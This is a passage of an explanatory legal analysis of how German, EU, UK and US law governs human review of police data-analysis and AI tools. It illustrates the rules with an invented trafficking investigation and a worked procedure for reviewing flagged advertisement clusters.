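The program automatically drew on three police databases. One held routine police records, including complaints, witness details and reports of traffic accidents. The state's interior ministry told the court that nobody in this database was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because having an entry in it was a form of involvement.

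Suppose police in Hesse hold three records about Dana Reyes. She once reported a stolen handbag, she witnessed a car crash outside a hotel, and her number is stored in a suspect's phone. The police obtained each record lawfully, and none suggests that she committed a crime. A program that links them might show a woman who is in contact with a suspect and spends time near a hotel. The program would have created that information by combining the records, without any officer having collected it.

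For this reason, the court treated automated analysis as a new intrusion that needs its own justification, even when police obtained the data lawfully. German law already restricted the use of police data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The court explained that this principle dates from a time when people did most of the linking of data and their working hours limited how much they could discover. The software is meant to remove that limit, and it can come close to producing a full profile of a person, partly from mere correlations.

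Hesse said it wanted the program because separate databases hide warnings of crimes, and that this had become obvious during a nationwide series of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi cell. The court agreed that automated analysis could find information that other methods would miss, and that the constitution allows such analysis in principle.

### How data and methods set the threshold

The judges held that what police must show before starting an analysis depends on which data and methods the law allows.

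| What the law allows | What police must show |
|---|---|
| Broad data or powerful methods that can profile people or draw uninvolved people into an investigation | An identifiable danger to life, physical safety, liberty or something equally important |
| Data and methods limited enough to make the intrusion clearly less serious | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or a lower level of danger to something of the highest importance |
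| Only what police could realistically have found by hand, or only the location of dangerous places | That they are respecting the limits on what the data may be used for |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts, not just general experience. The facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. A woman's statement that a named man plans to move two captives to another city next week would probably meet this standard, but a belief that traffickers must be somewhere among 200,000 advertisements would not.

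The court considered open-ended searches more intrusive than searches for a known person or fact, and was especially concerned about software that rates how dangerous someone is. By these criteria, looking up a phone number from a victim's statement is a fairly mild intrusion, while searching every record for people who resemble organisers, as the invented unit does, is probably a serious one.

A search can be less intrusive if a person takes part while it is running. The court observed that it helps to limit how many matching steps the software may perform before someone has to prompt it to continue. In the Reyes case, a program with such a limit might have stopped after linking the two phone numbers. An analyst would then have had to decide whether to also search hotel registers.

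The German court would allow police to use self-learning systems only with special safeguards. A state that wants to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude such systems by law.

### Why checking each case was not enough

Both states argued that their laws were already limited, because police could use the analysis only in "justified individual cases". Hesse's police also checked before every analysis that the legal conditions were met. The court found that this ruled out purely speculative searches but fell far short of requiring an identifiable danger.

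The hearing showed that the checks restricted little in practice. For some types of crime, police assumed that one offence would lead to others. They also routinely treated everything in the program as suitable for every case, and the judges found it hard to imagine how anyone could assess each item in such a large collection. The data also had no source labels, so an officer might not know whether a fact came from a traffic accident or intrusive surveillance.

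Hesse's police did not use all the powers the law gave them, but this made no difference to the outcome. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, including methods the software could not yet perform.

The ruling's reasoning suggests that having an officer approve the results at the end would not be enough, though the ruling does not directly address this. By then, the software has already combined the records of many uninvolved people and produced a profile that the officer can read. Rejecting the profile may prevent a traffic stop, but the search has already taken place.

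The court still relied on people for other tasks. It required written reasons in each case for analysing particular datasets. It also suggested that data protection officers could check cases at random, which would be hard to do without those reasons.

The court struck down Hamburg's preventive power with immediate effect but let Hesse keep its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. To use it during that time, police in Hesse had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger people's lives or the state. They also had to explain in writing why the data were suitable, and could not use information from phone surveillance, undercover officers or informants.

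### The argument over Palantir

After the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, stressed that analysis remained possible in principle and promised a legal basis for VeRA, the state's planned system for searching across police databases, according to Euro Security's *Interior Minister Joachim Herrmann announces*. The civil rights organisation GFF, which brought the case, called the ruling its first significant success on the issue. It lists two further constitutional complaints about police data analysis.

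At the hearing, government representatives described the software as traditional police work with "more power". GFF objected that the program can link two people just because they share an address or football club. The court answered that enough additional power changes the nature of police work, because police can build profiles that no team of officers could assemble by hand.

The judges also warned that software from private companies or foreign states could let outsiders manipulate or access data unnoticed, though they did not find that Palantir had done this. A German-made program might reduce that risk, but the laws would still have been unconstitutional because they set almost no limits on data or methods. Changing supplier also would not prevent a false link between Dana Reyes and a hotel guest.

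The new complaints matter because the 2023 ruling left important issues open. The court did not decide whether the existing safeguards were adequate for AI, because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail. It also ruled only on preventing crimes, so it set no rules for analysing data to solve past crimes.

### A credit score that was already a decision

In December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU considered when a score is more than advice. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Thomas Helbing's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated it and to have the data erased.

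The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, but a bank decided whether to lend. One could therefore argue that the score was not a decision and that the bank's decision was not fully automated.

The court rejected that division. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this depended on the referring German court's report that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In *SCHUFA case*, the law firm TLT describes a second reason. If the score did not count as a decision, applicants would lose protection, because the rules on automated decisions would not apply to the agency that calculated it.

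Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read the restriction as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions, and Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law allowed this kind of scoring. The CJEU therefore did not find that SCHUFA had acted illegally.

### Could a police ranking be a decision?

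Suppose the hypothetical police unit reviews 20 clusters a month, approves 19 of them and puts every suspected organiser's car on a watchlist. The software's ranking then largely determines which cars police stop. A court that applied the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could treat the ranking as the decision, even though an analyst signed every file.

The SCHUFA test is about how strongly the outcome depends on the score, so it would not matter whether the analysts were right to agree. The 95% agreement rate for VioGén, the Spanish risk tool, would be relevant evidence under this test, although it does not prove automation bias. In 2019, by contrast, reviewers rejected about four in five air passenger matches, so a match did not in practice decide whether the police received someone's name.

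The 880 clusters below the unit's cut-off fit the test even better in one respect, because a low rank always meant no investigation. But a court would also have to find a serious effect on someone, and it is uncertain whether the lack of an investigation would count. A trafficking victim in cluster 21 may lose a chance of rescue, while an independent sex worker in cluster 22 benefits from being left alone.

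The biggest obstacle to applying SCHUFA to police work is that it interpreted the GDPR, which generally does not apply when police process data to fight crime. The CJEU explained in its passenger ruling that the Law Enforcement Directive covers that work instead. The directive has its own rule on automated decisions, which SCHUFA did not interpret. A court could still use the same reasoning, because police and software companies can each claim that the other made the decision, just as a bank and a credit agency can. But a low credit score leads directly to a refused loan, whereas a police lead may go through several more checks before anything happens to the person.

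The reasoning may apply more easily to some private suppliers. In the passenger case, the CJEU held that the GDPR still covers airlines when they collect bookings and send them to the authorities, because airlines have no public powers. A company that scores advertisements on its own initiative and sells the results to police might be in a similar position. If detectives nearly always acted on its scores, the company could be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A contractor that processes data only on police instructions would be harder to compare with SCHUFA.

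### What the rulings require of reviewers

A careful reviewer could satisfy the passenger ruling while working from a search that was unlawful under the German one. Police might also run a narrow, justified search on the right data and then accept every score without thinking. The German limits on data and methods would not solve that problem, but the SCHUFA reasoning might expose it.

None of the rulings sets a maximum error rate or a minimum time for each review. The passenger ruling requires adequate resources but does not specify how many cases one person can handle. SCHUFA leaves open how often a person must depart from a score before they no longer draw "strongly" on it. A court could consider that question only if police recorded how often they reject outputs, which TOEX's published indicators do not include.

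The CJEU required more independence for later police requests for stored passenger data than for the review of new matches. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent body with no part in the investigation must approve a request before police get the data. The unit that ran the software does the first review of a new match. Those reviewers may be fair, but they have more reason than an outsider to want the system to look useful.

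It is also unclear who knows enough to do the review. Brandner and Louban (2024), in *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, drew on interviews with German police and found that investigators often don't understand how the systems work, while data analysts may not know enough about the case to judge what a result means. They suggest posts that combine both kinds of expertise. In Dana Reyes's case, an analyst could have seen that the hotel link was based on an initial, and an investigator could have phoned the hotel, but each would have needed the other's knowledge.

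## What the EU AI Act and UK law require of the human reviewer

Suppose an analyst opens the Reyes cluster, reads the one-page lead for two minutes and clicks "accept". Two minutes is long enough to skim seven advertisements but not to trace the hotel booking back to an initial. A detective then applies for a warrant to search Dana Reyes's home, writing that analysis has identified her as the probable organiser of a network in two cities. Whether the law requires a better review depends on the country and, in the EU, also on the date, because the most detailed EU rules for reviewers do not apply until December 2027.

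### What the software must let a reviewer do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems classed as "high-risk". Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems. It mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Police treating a lead as proof would be an obvious example of such misuse.

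The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify them for the police to carry out. Either way, the reviewer must be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not discuss network analysis here, so the examples on the right are only suggestions.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean for the Reyes cluster |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The tool gives the error rate of its name matching and warns that one advertisement holds the two cities together |
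| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes real cases in which the tool was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that "organiser" means a central position in the graph |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejecting the lead also removes her car from the watchlist |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The analyst can stop the tool sending names to other databases |

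The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest, because it requires only that the reviewer be aware of the bias. Awareness did not stop the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment from following biased advice.

Article 14 also concerns what the reviewer is able to do, not what they do. A provider whose tool showed where each link came from could have complied fully even if the analyst never looked. But the provider would be at fault if the tool showed only the words "probable organiser" and not the name match they were based on, and a longer review might not have helped.

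### What the police must do

Police forces that use a high-risk system are "deployers", and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out their duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the four conditions for effective oversight, particularly knowledge and the power to change the outcome, but they don't cover the reviewer's motives.

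They don't mention time either. A defence lawyer could argue that a unit has not given its analysts the necessary support if its workload leaves them two minutes per cluster. That argument seems reasonable, but Article 26 sets no minimum review time to support it. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Police must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. They do not have to include sensitive operational data in these reports.

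Police must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A log might show that the analyst spent two minutes on the file and never opened the hotel register. Dana Reyes's trial could easily begin more than six months later, so a force that deleted its logs after six months would destroy the best evidence of how carefully anyone had checked. Keeping the logs until the case ended would suit the system's purpose better.

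Most deployers of a high-risk system must tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. For police, the Act instead applies the information rules in the Law Enforcement Directive, which let countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. Reyes might therefore learn about the analysis only from the warrant papers, if the detective mentioned it there.

### The two-person check for biometric matches

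Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone by comparing their face with those in a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament can therefore remove the second check for police, whose mistakes may lead to an arrest.

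Article 26 adds rules for police who run such searches on recorded material. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval within 48 hours from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. They don't need approval to first identify a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They must document every search in the police file, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the result.

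Detroit's settlement is stricter on that last point. Its police can't seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, whereas a European officer might argue that adding a line-up means the decision no longer rests "solely" on the match.

Neither the two-person rule nor the approval rule covers links between phone numbers, names or writing styles, so a single analyst can accept the Reyes cluster. This is hard to justify, because a false link can lead to the same search or arrest as a false face match.

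### Whether network analysis is high-risk

All these duties depend on whether the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed "crime analytics" about people as high-risk, meaning tools that let police search large, complex datasets from different sources for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. That is close to a definition of network analysis, so these tools would fairly clearly have been high-risk. The Council, which represents national governments, removed the category in its 2022 negotiating position, and the final Act does not include it.

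The final list of high-risk uses is Annex III. Its law enforcement entry, point 6, covers five uses:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing someone's risk of offending, if not solely by profiling
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this list. Consultation ran until 23 July, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The draft is not binding, but regulators will probably read the Act similarly.

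Much of the process that produced the Reyes lead seems to fall outside the evidence category. The draft guidelines exclude extracting and linking data, clustering documents, detecting duplicates and searching a knowledge graph, because none of these evaluates whether evidence is reliable. They also exclude software that flags sex advertisements likely to involve trafficking.

The draft adds in brackets that such tasks are therefore outside point 6 altogether. This doesn't follow, because a tool that never evaluates evidence can still profile people. The draft itself says elsewhere that software for sorting child abuse images might still be high-risk under another category.

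Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. Labelling a phone's owner a "probable organiser" is probably profiling, because the label is a judgment about her behaviour, while listing all advertisements with her phone number probably isn't. The draft's examples of profiling include a system that uses people's posts and networks to flag them as potential extremists.

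Other examples show how much the classification depends on the form of the output. A program that links crime reports into a possible series by the same offender is outside the profiling category, even if it uses descriptions of suspects and victims, provided it does not attach its forecasts to a particular person. A number-plate reader that looks for a specific car is also outside, as is software that looks for suspicious bank transactions, unless the software adds personal data and assesses the people behind the accounts. The app trialled in north-west England would be harder to classify under these rules, because searching for suspicious journeys could amount to evaluating drivers' movements.

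Trafficking tools raise the same difficulty. A tool that scores a person's risk of being trafficked from signs such as missing documents or control by others is high-risk, while one that flags advertisements is outside the evidence category. But an advertisement often describes one woman and gives her phone number, so a score for the advertisement can amount to a score for her. A provider could be tempted to change the label on the screen without changing the analysis.

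The draft limits this in two ways. First, regulators should classify several programs as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. A company could not treat the name matcher, the clustering program and the ranking as three harmless tools if it sold them together to find suspects. Second, requiring a human to approve the results does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, since the reviewer does not change the system's purpose. The "decision support only" label that Warren and colleagues gave link analysis in the United States would not determine whether it is high-risk in the EU.

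Providers can still exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment, among other conditions. The Act's introduction gives indexing, searching and linking as examples of preparation. But ranking material by usefulness is more than a procedural task, and recommending a conclusion about a case is more than preparation. Under Article 6, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system that profiles people cannot be exempted. Providers that claim an exemption must document their reasons before selling the system and give them to national authorities on request.

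On this reading, the software that labelled Dana Reyes is high-risk, while a plain search engine for advertisements may not be. A detective could draw the same false conclusion from the search results, without any of Article 14's protections.

The draft also places a company or university in the police category if police delegate work to it or ask it to support specific cases, but not if it acts on its own behalf. A firm that searched advertisements on its own initiative and sent police the names it found might therefore fall outside that category.

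### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI even with human oversight, including assessing or predicting someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

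Under the draft guidelines, the exception applies when there is already reasonable suspicion of the person, and this timing matters most for the Reyes case. If a woman had told police that Dana Reyes moved her between cities against her will, a detective could have used the software to look for supporting advertisements. But nobody suspected Reyes until the ranking displayed her cluster. The analyst's two-minute review came afterwards, so the software had no earlier human assessment to support.

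The provider could argue that the tool looks for people involved in past crimes and does not predict future ones. A court might accept this, in which case the software would probably still be high-risk profiling but not illegal. The provider could also argue that the result does not rest solely on profiling, since phone records and hotel bookings are verifiable facts. This argument is weaker, because lending a phone and paying for rooms are not directly linked to any crime.

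### Which EU rules apply now

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The new compliance date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used by police, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, which will help companies show that they comply. This is a benefit if the standards turn Article 14's general wording into something testers can measure.

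Some existing tools may have more time. The 2024 Act generally exempted systems already on the market until their design changed significantly, but gave those intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also clarified which systems qualify for this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Police who want Article 14's protections sooner could write them into their contracts with suppliers.

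If the analyst accepted the Reyes cluster today, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply. The ban might apply, and an older law would apply.

### The Law Enforcement Directive and the Dutch guidance

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, requires each country to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can allow such decisions by law, but must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or sex life.

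Police could reply that the warrant application was not solely automated, because an analyst accepted the cluster and a detective wrote the application. The directive does not specify how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. The SCHUFA ruling suggests an answer for credit scores, but it was made under a different law.

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to fill this gap. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its March consultation document, drew on court decisions, scientific literature and its staff's experience. The final guidance followed in July. The regulator's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), relates the guidance to both the GDPR and Article 11. The guidance gives organisations practical advice but does not change the law.

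Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, says that human intervention must not be symbolic. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that reviewers must also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. This requirement is useful in a trafficking case because the file may not show why two women used the same phone. An analyst who spent two minutes reading only the software's summary has probably not considered such factors.

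The consultation draft also recommended counting how often reviewers reject an output, as a starting point for further investigation, and testing reviewers with planted errors. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) quotes both suggestions, along with a warning that organisations should not shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. So if analysts accept 19 of 20 planted errors, the police force has to change the process.

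In October 2024, the Dutch regulator also accepted that public bodies may, without a specific law, use automated risk selection to flag people for scrutiny, if a person then meaningfully assesses whether to follow up (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The body must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and must check again periodically. The regulator later applied these conditions to the Dutch tax authority. They were written for administration and supervision, so they don't automatically govern criminal investigations, but a police unit could use the same checks on its ranking of 900 clusters. These checks would be more likely than a review of single files to reveal, for example, that the ranking favours clusters that include Asian women.

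### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

The UK rewrote its own version of the rule in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which inserted new sections into the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The police provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a reviewer's click is not necessarily enough. This improves on a test that only requires a person to take part.

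The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. In the Reyes case, profiling produced almost all of the decision, because the analyst added no facts and the detective repeated the conclusion. This is a good argument that the analyst's involvement was not meaningful.

The police could argue that they only applied for the warrant and that a judge would decide whether to issue it. That argument may succeed, but the protection would then depend on whether police mention the software in the application. The watchlist entry would be a clearer test of the rule because police made that decision themselves and it led directly to a stop.

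The decision might be legal even if it was solely automated. Before the change, police could make such a decision only if a law required or authorised it. They now need such a law only if the decision is based at least partly on sensitive data and the person has not explicitly consented. Data about someone's sex life are sensitive, so this restriction could well cover decisions based on advertisements for sex, though a court might distinguish a person's work from their private life.

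For other significant decisions, police can rely on automation if they give the person affected information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Police can skip these steps where necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

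This exemption exists because police can't invite a suspected trafficker to comment on a search warrant before they search. But the law does not require the reconsideration to come before the search either, so officers could search Dana Reyes's home before anyone checks the hotel register. A force could avoid this by doing the full review before it applies for the warrant. This would rarely endanger an investigation, because the suspect need not know about the review.

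With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to decide whether a two-minute review is enough.

The test for the intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision that an analyst could reject would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if the analyst never considered rejecting it.

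### Guidance for British police

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the new test. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* explains that reviewers must be involved before a decision takes effect, be able to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. They must review every decision this way, because spot checks leave some people without review. Organisations should record how and when a person was involved.

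The two-minute review would probably fail this standard unless the analyst could show they had considered the name match. However, ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* covers the general data protection rules and refers police to separate guidance. That guidance, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is marked as under review and still describes the old rule. Police can still borrow the draft's standards because the two laws use the same phrase.

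More specific guidance would probably help. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The National Police Chiefs' Council's 2023 covenant on AI, a voluntary code, commits forces to using AI in ways that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. A force that followed it would tell the judge that software had linked Reyes to the hotel, and would be able to explain how. But the covenant gives Reyes no enforceable right to that disclosure or explanation.

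In 2026, Liberty called for a named person to be accountable, which would make it easier to find out who was responsible. Naming the analyst could make them a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the effects of a workload that someone else set. A senior officer who can change the matching rule, hire another analyst or withdraw the tool would be a better choice, as long as the analyst still has to explain their own decision.

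### US federal rules on high-impact AI

The main US federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, and it presumes that identifying criminal suspects qualifies. The test depends on the role of the output, so it could cover network analysis without the need to settle whether the tool profiles people. The Reyes cluster was the only real basis for the warrant application.

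Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff and human oversight. An agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply unless an official grants a waiver. The requirement to test first is closer to Green's proposal than anything in the UK's police rules is, because those rules govern the decision rather than the choice of tool.

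The memorandum binds federal agencies such as the FBI, not city or county police. If a local detective applied for the Reyes warrant, the limits would come from the US Constitution, state law and any department policy.

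## A worked procedure for reviewing a large trafficking network

Laws that require human review mostly leave police to decide how long it should take. An invented example shows how quickly a unit runs out of review time, and how it could use the time it has.

Suppose the police unit that found Dana Reyes now covers the whole country. Its software has sorted advertisements into 12,000 clusters, 2% of which involve trafficking. The software flags 80% of the trafficking clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

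### 780 flags and 180 hours

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | 192 | 48 | 240 |
| No trafficking | 588 | 11,172 | 11,760 |
| Total | 780 | 11,220 | 12,000 |

Only about 25% of the flags (192 of 780) are correct, so police who acted on every flag would be wrong about three times out of four. The tool is still useful, because a cluster picked at random would involve trafficking just 2% of the time.

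A real unit wouldn't know these numbers, and precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 0.5% of clusters involved trafficking, the same tool would produce 645 flags, of which 48 (7%) would be correct, but the analysts' screen would look much the same.

A full review of one flagged cluster takes two hours. The analyst reads the advertisements, opens the saved page behind each important link and looks for innocent explanations. Reviewing all 780 clusters this way would take 1,560 hours, but the unit has only 180 hours, or just under 14 minutes per cluster. In that time an analyst can open a few pages, but can't find out from a hotel which person named Reyes paid for the rooms.

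The unit could instead review 90 clusters properly. If it chose them at random from the flags, about 22 would involve trafficking. It could find more by starting with flags that have support from outside the software, such as clusters whose phone numbers also appear in tip-offs, missing-person reports or referrals from charities. It should accept only exact matches, so that name matching doesn't add more false links.

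Suppose 20% of the correct flags have such a record and only 2% of the wrong ones do. The comparison would pick out about 38 correct flags and 12 wrong ones, and reviewing all 50 would take 100 hours. The unit could spend the other 80 hours on 40 flags drawn at random from the remainder, and about eight of those would be correct. It would reach about 46 real cases instead of 22 in the same 180 hours.

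The procedure includes a random draw because analysts would otherwise never see victims who have no friend, neighbour or charity to report their case.

Even so, nobody would have reviewed 690 of the flags, including about 146 real cases. The unit should record these as "not reviewed", never as "cleared", and report the number to whoever sets its budget. Otherwise, flags below the cut-off are dropped without anyone deciding to drop them, as happened with the 880 clusters in the first example.

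### The 48 cases that the tool missed

Reviewers who check only flagged clusters learn nothing about the 48 trafficking clusters that the tool didn't flag. The unit can also check a random sample of the 11,220 unflagged clusters, but if it checks 300, the chance of finding no missed cases is (1 − 48/11,220)³⁰⁰, or about 28%.

Finding no missed victims in 300 random checks would be weak reassurance, although a manager could truthfully announce it. Even if the tool had missed 112 cases, 1% of the unflagged clusters, 300 checks would find none of them about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 48, the unit would need to check about 700 clusters, which would take 1,400 hours. Even 300 checks would take 600 hours, more than three times what the unit has for everything.

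A quicker test uses cases that police learned about without the tool. Suppose victims or charities have reported 20 trafficking operations whose advertisements are in the data, and the tool had flagged 16 of them before anyone entered those reports into it. That suggests a catch rate of 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. An analyst could do this in a day. The result may be too favourable, because operations whose victims manage to reach help could also be easier for software to spot.

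Neither test covers trafficking that leaves no trace in sex advertisements. In the latest global report from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, summarised in Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026), sexual exploitation accounted for 40% of the victims detected in 2024 and forced labour for 38%. A unit that searches only sex advertisements will probably miss people forced to work on farms or in online scam centres, however good its software is.

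### Matching the review to what happens next

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what police do next, so the unit can accept weak evidence for mild steps and require stronger evidence as the consequences grow.

Requiring more evidence also excludes real cases. Suppose one kind of outside fact, such as a hospital report, turns up in 60% of trafficking cases and 10% of the others. If the unit pursued only flags with one such fact, it would keep 115 correct flags and 59 wrong ones, so about two thirds would be correct. If it required two such facts, independent of each other, it would keep 69 correct flags and six wrong ones. Precision would rise to 92%, but the unit would have set aside 123 real cases.

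The second fact helps only if it is independent. The hotel booking in the Reyes file depended on the name match, so it added nothing.

Two independent facts are a reasonable minimum before an arrest. But it would be cruel to require them before anyone offers a woman help. One workable set of rules would be:

| Next step | Check at source | Corroboration | Who signs | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
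| More searching of police records | The saved page behind the link that prompts the search | None, if a person can see the link on the page | Analyst | The question, the databases, rejected links and searches that found nothing |
| Surveillance | Every link between the person and the suspected crime | One outside fact | Detective and a senior officer from another team, plus a court where the law requires it | Evidence for and against, an end date and refused requests |
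| Contact with a possible victim | Whether the phone number or address is current and hers | None for an offer of help, one outside fact for a police visit | Detective and victim support specialist | Who approached her and how, what she wanted, and decisions not to approach |
| Arrest | Every fact in the application, in its original form | Two independent outside facts, at least one about force, fraud, coercion or a child | Detective, senior officer and prosecutor, plus a judge if police need a warrant | The software's role, contrary evidence, whether the suspect may be a victim, and refused applications |
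| Asset freezing | Who controls the account and what the payments were for | Financial records tying the money to the crime, plus one outside fact about exploitation | Financial investigator and prosecutor, plus a court where the law requires it | The amount, money left for living costs, a review date and rejected requests |

An "outside fact" must not come from the software or from anyone who has seen its output. For example, if police send a charity a list of suspicious phone numbers and the charity later reports one of them as worrying, the report may look like a new source even though the number came from the police.

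Contact needs the most careful judgment. About a quarter of the flags are correct, which may be enough to justify a message from a support worker with a number to call. It doesn't justify sending two officers to someone's door, because about three quarters of the people they visited would not be victims. Even a message can be dangerous if a trafficker reads the recipient's phone, so the support specialist should choose the method of contact.

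Immigration status also affects whether contact works. GRETA is the Council of Europe's independent expert group on trafficking. According to the Council's *GRETA holds its 58th plenary meeting* (2026), the threat of quick removal from the country makes victims reluctant to come forward and cooperate. GRETA also urged Luxembourg not to make help for victims depend on criminal proceedings. A unit that follows this advice would keep offering support to a woman after closing the case against her suspected trafficker.

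Before an arrest, someone must check whether the apparent organiser is a victim. Xinhua reports that forcing people to commit crimes for a trafficker's profit is now the third most frequently detected form of trafficking. GRETA supports the "non-punishment principle" in the Council of Europe's trafficking convention, which requires countries to make it possible not to penalise victims for unlawful acts that traffickers compelled them to commit. Checking only after an arrest could leave a victim in custody for months, even if the principle later spares her a sentence.

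Financial evidence can be valuable but ambiguous. The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* describes how AI at the bank Santander flagged unusual activity on a 34-year-old customer's account, which led to the discovery of a trafficking network. The customer had been making regular payments to budget airlines, among others, and each transaction looked unremarkable on its own. Daniel Reyes, the roofer, might pay for his crew's flights and phones in the same way. Charities and other civil society groups could help by comparing financial data with what they know of trafficking on the ground, according to a workshop at a 2025 conference in Malta (Council of Europe, 2025).

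Asset freezing can also hurt the wrong person even when the suspected crime took place. Traffickers can run money through a victim's account, and if police freeze it, she may be unable to pay for food or a room away from the trafficker. The table therefore requires a check on who controls the account, since that may not be the person named on it.

The analyst must record a reason for each rejection, such as "name match unsupported", "shared phone explained" or "cannot tell". If the analyst can't tell, the link should not count as support for the next step. Rejecting a link must also remove it from every system that received it. Otherwise the software will merge Dana Reyes with the hotel guest again next month, and another analyst will have to catch the same error.

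### Delay for victims and harm from mistakes

Careful review also harms people when it delays help to trafficking victims. Safe House Project's *June Policy Brief Ethical AI and Technology* (2026), from an American anti-trafficking charity, lists delayed responses among the persistent gaps in the system, alongside failures to identify victims and poor coordination between agencies. Someone who is being raped every day while her file waits in a queue has strong reason to object to a procedure that protects other people from inconvenience.

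Most of the delay in the invented unit comes from the queue, though. A full review takes two hours, but one analyst would need about ten months to get through all 780 flags. Reviews of 14 minutes would clear the queue in five weeks. If these quick reviews caught half of the wrong flags and full reviews caught 90%, about 294 wrong clusters would go forward instead of 59.

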